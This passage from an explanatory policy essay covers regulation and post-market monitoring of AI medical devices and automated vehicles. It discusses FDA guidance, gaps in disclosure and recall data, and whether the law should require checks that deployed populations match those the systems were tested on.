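The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final since August 2025) advises manufacturers on what to put in a plan but isn't binding. Such a plan could speed up the response to a failed assumption, for example by setting out in advance how to retrain a model for a new scanner. But the plan covers changes to the device, so a change in the patients alone wouldn't trigger it.

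Separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers monitoring after launch. It was still a draft in April 2026, and the agency had put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

Manufacturers also report incidents to the FDA, which publishes them in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or wrong. The database doesn't record how representative a model's training and validation data were. So if a device misses a tumour, the report won't show whether the patient resembled the people in the original tests.

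According to Sidley's summary of the draft, the UN regulation on automated vehicles adopted in June 2026 combines a written operational design domain (the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in) with monitoring in service. The monitoring duty covers performance and incidents, which regulators can compare with the conditions in the written domain. UN vehicle rules normally take effect at least six months after countries are notified, so this one was probably not yet in force in December 2026. It might also miss a failure like Waymo's in San Francisco, where more cars requested confirmation at once than the system could handle.

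### How far practice follows

A review of public summaries for 692 AI health devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that 62 of the summaries (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues cite this review when they say that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment. But the 9% reflects only what manufacturers disclosed. A manufacturer may monitor its device without running such a study, or run one that the summary leaves out, so the share that monitor their devices could be much higher.

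The same review also found that 78% of the summaries gave no demographic information about the patients in the tests. A hospital that relied on one of those summaries couldn't compare its own patients with those in the tests.

Researchers who later studied AI devices make a similar point about public records in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. They write that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency has channels that outsiders can't see. They consider this secrecy a problem in itself, because clinicians can't read what manufacturers tell the agency.

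More recent studies count failures instead of plans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of 950 devices authorised up to November 2024, which found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That suggests many of the faults were present at launch, although a device can also be used from the first day on patients unlike those it was developed for. Neither set of figures separates software faults from changes in use, and neither updates the 9% figure.

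### Should the law require checks of the context?

The best argument for a legal duty to check these assumptions is that the checks are fast. A hospital may need a year to collect enough outcomes to detect a fall in accuracy, but it can count its patients' ages in an afternoon. A law that requires only performance monitoring and incident reports leaves out this earliest warning. Companies also have weak reasons to check voluntarily, since a small group of users brings in little money and bears most of the harm itself. And investigators can't reconstruct each group's original share of users after an accident if nobody recorded it.

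Legislators have already accepted the objection about cost once. In the preamble to its amendment, the European Union gives late standards and a heavier burden than expected as reasons for the delay, and argues that dropping the compulsory template lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. A rigid duty could also backfire. If the law required companies to test every new language, the cheapest way to comply would be to block the smaller ones. Many changes in the mix of users are harmless, and a company that had to investigate them all would have less money for the dangerous ones.

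Privacy is a harder objection, because checking for some groups requires information that people would rather not give, such as ethnicity or proof of age. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not share it. Under this exception, a hospital could tell a developer that the developer's model fails more often for one ethnic group, but couldn't send the records that would help explain why. The Act permits this processing for systems that aren't high-risk but doesn't require anyone to do it.

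A limited duty would avoid most of these problems. Companies whose systems can cause serious harm would record the shares they tested for, count current use in totals, and report when a share crossed the limit they had set. They would choose how to respond. Most already have the data on languages and devices. An occasional voluntary survey could cover age and ethnicity, less accurately than an identity check but much less intrusively. Buyers can act without waiting for a law. The researchers quoted by AuntMinnie suggest that insurers pay only for AI devices with a demonstrated benefit, and a hospital could refuse to buy a device until the manufacturer discloses whom it was tested on.
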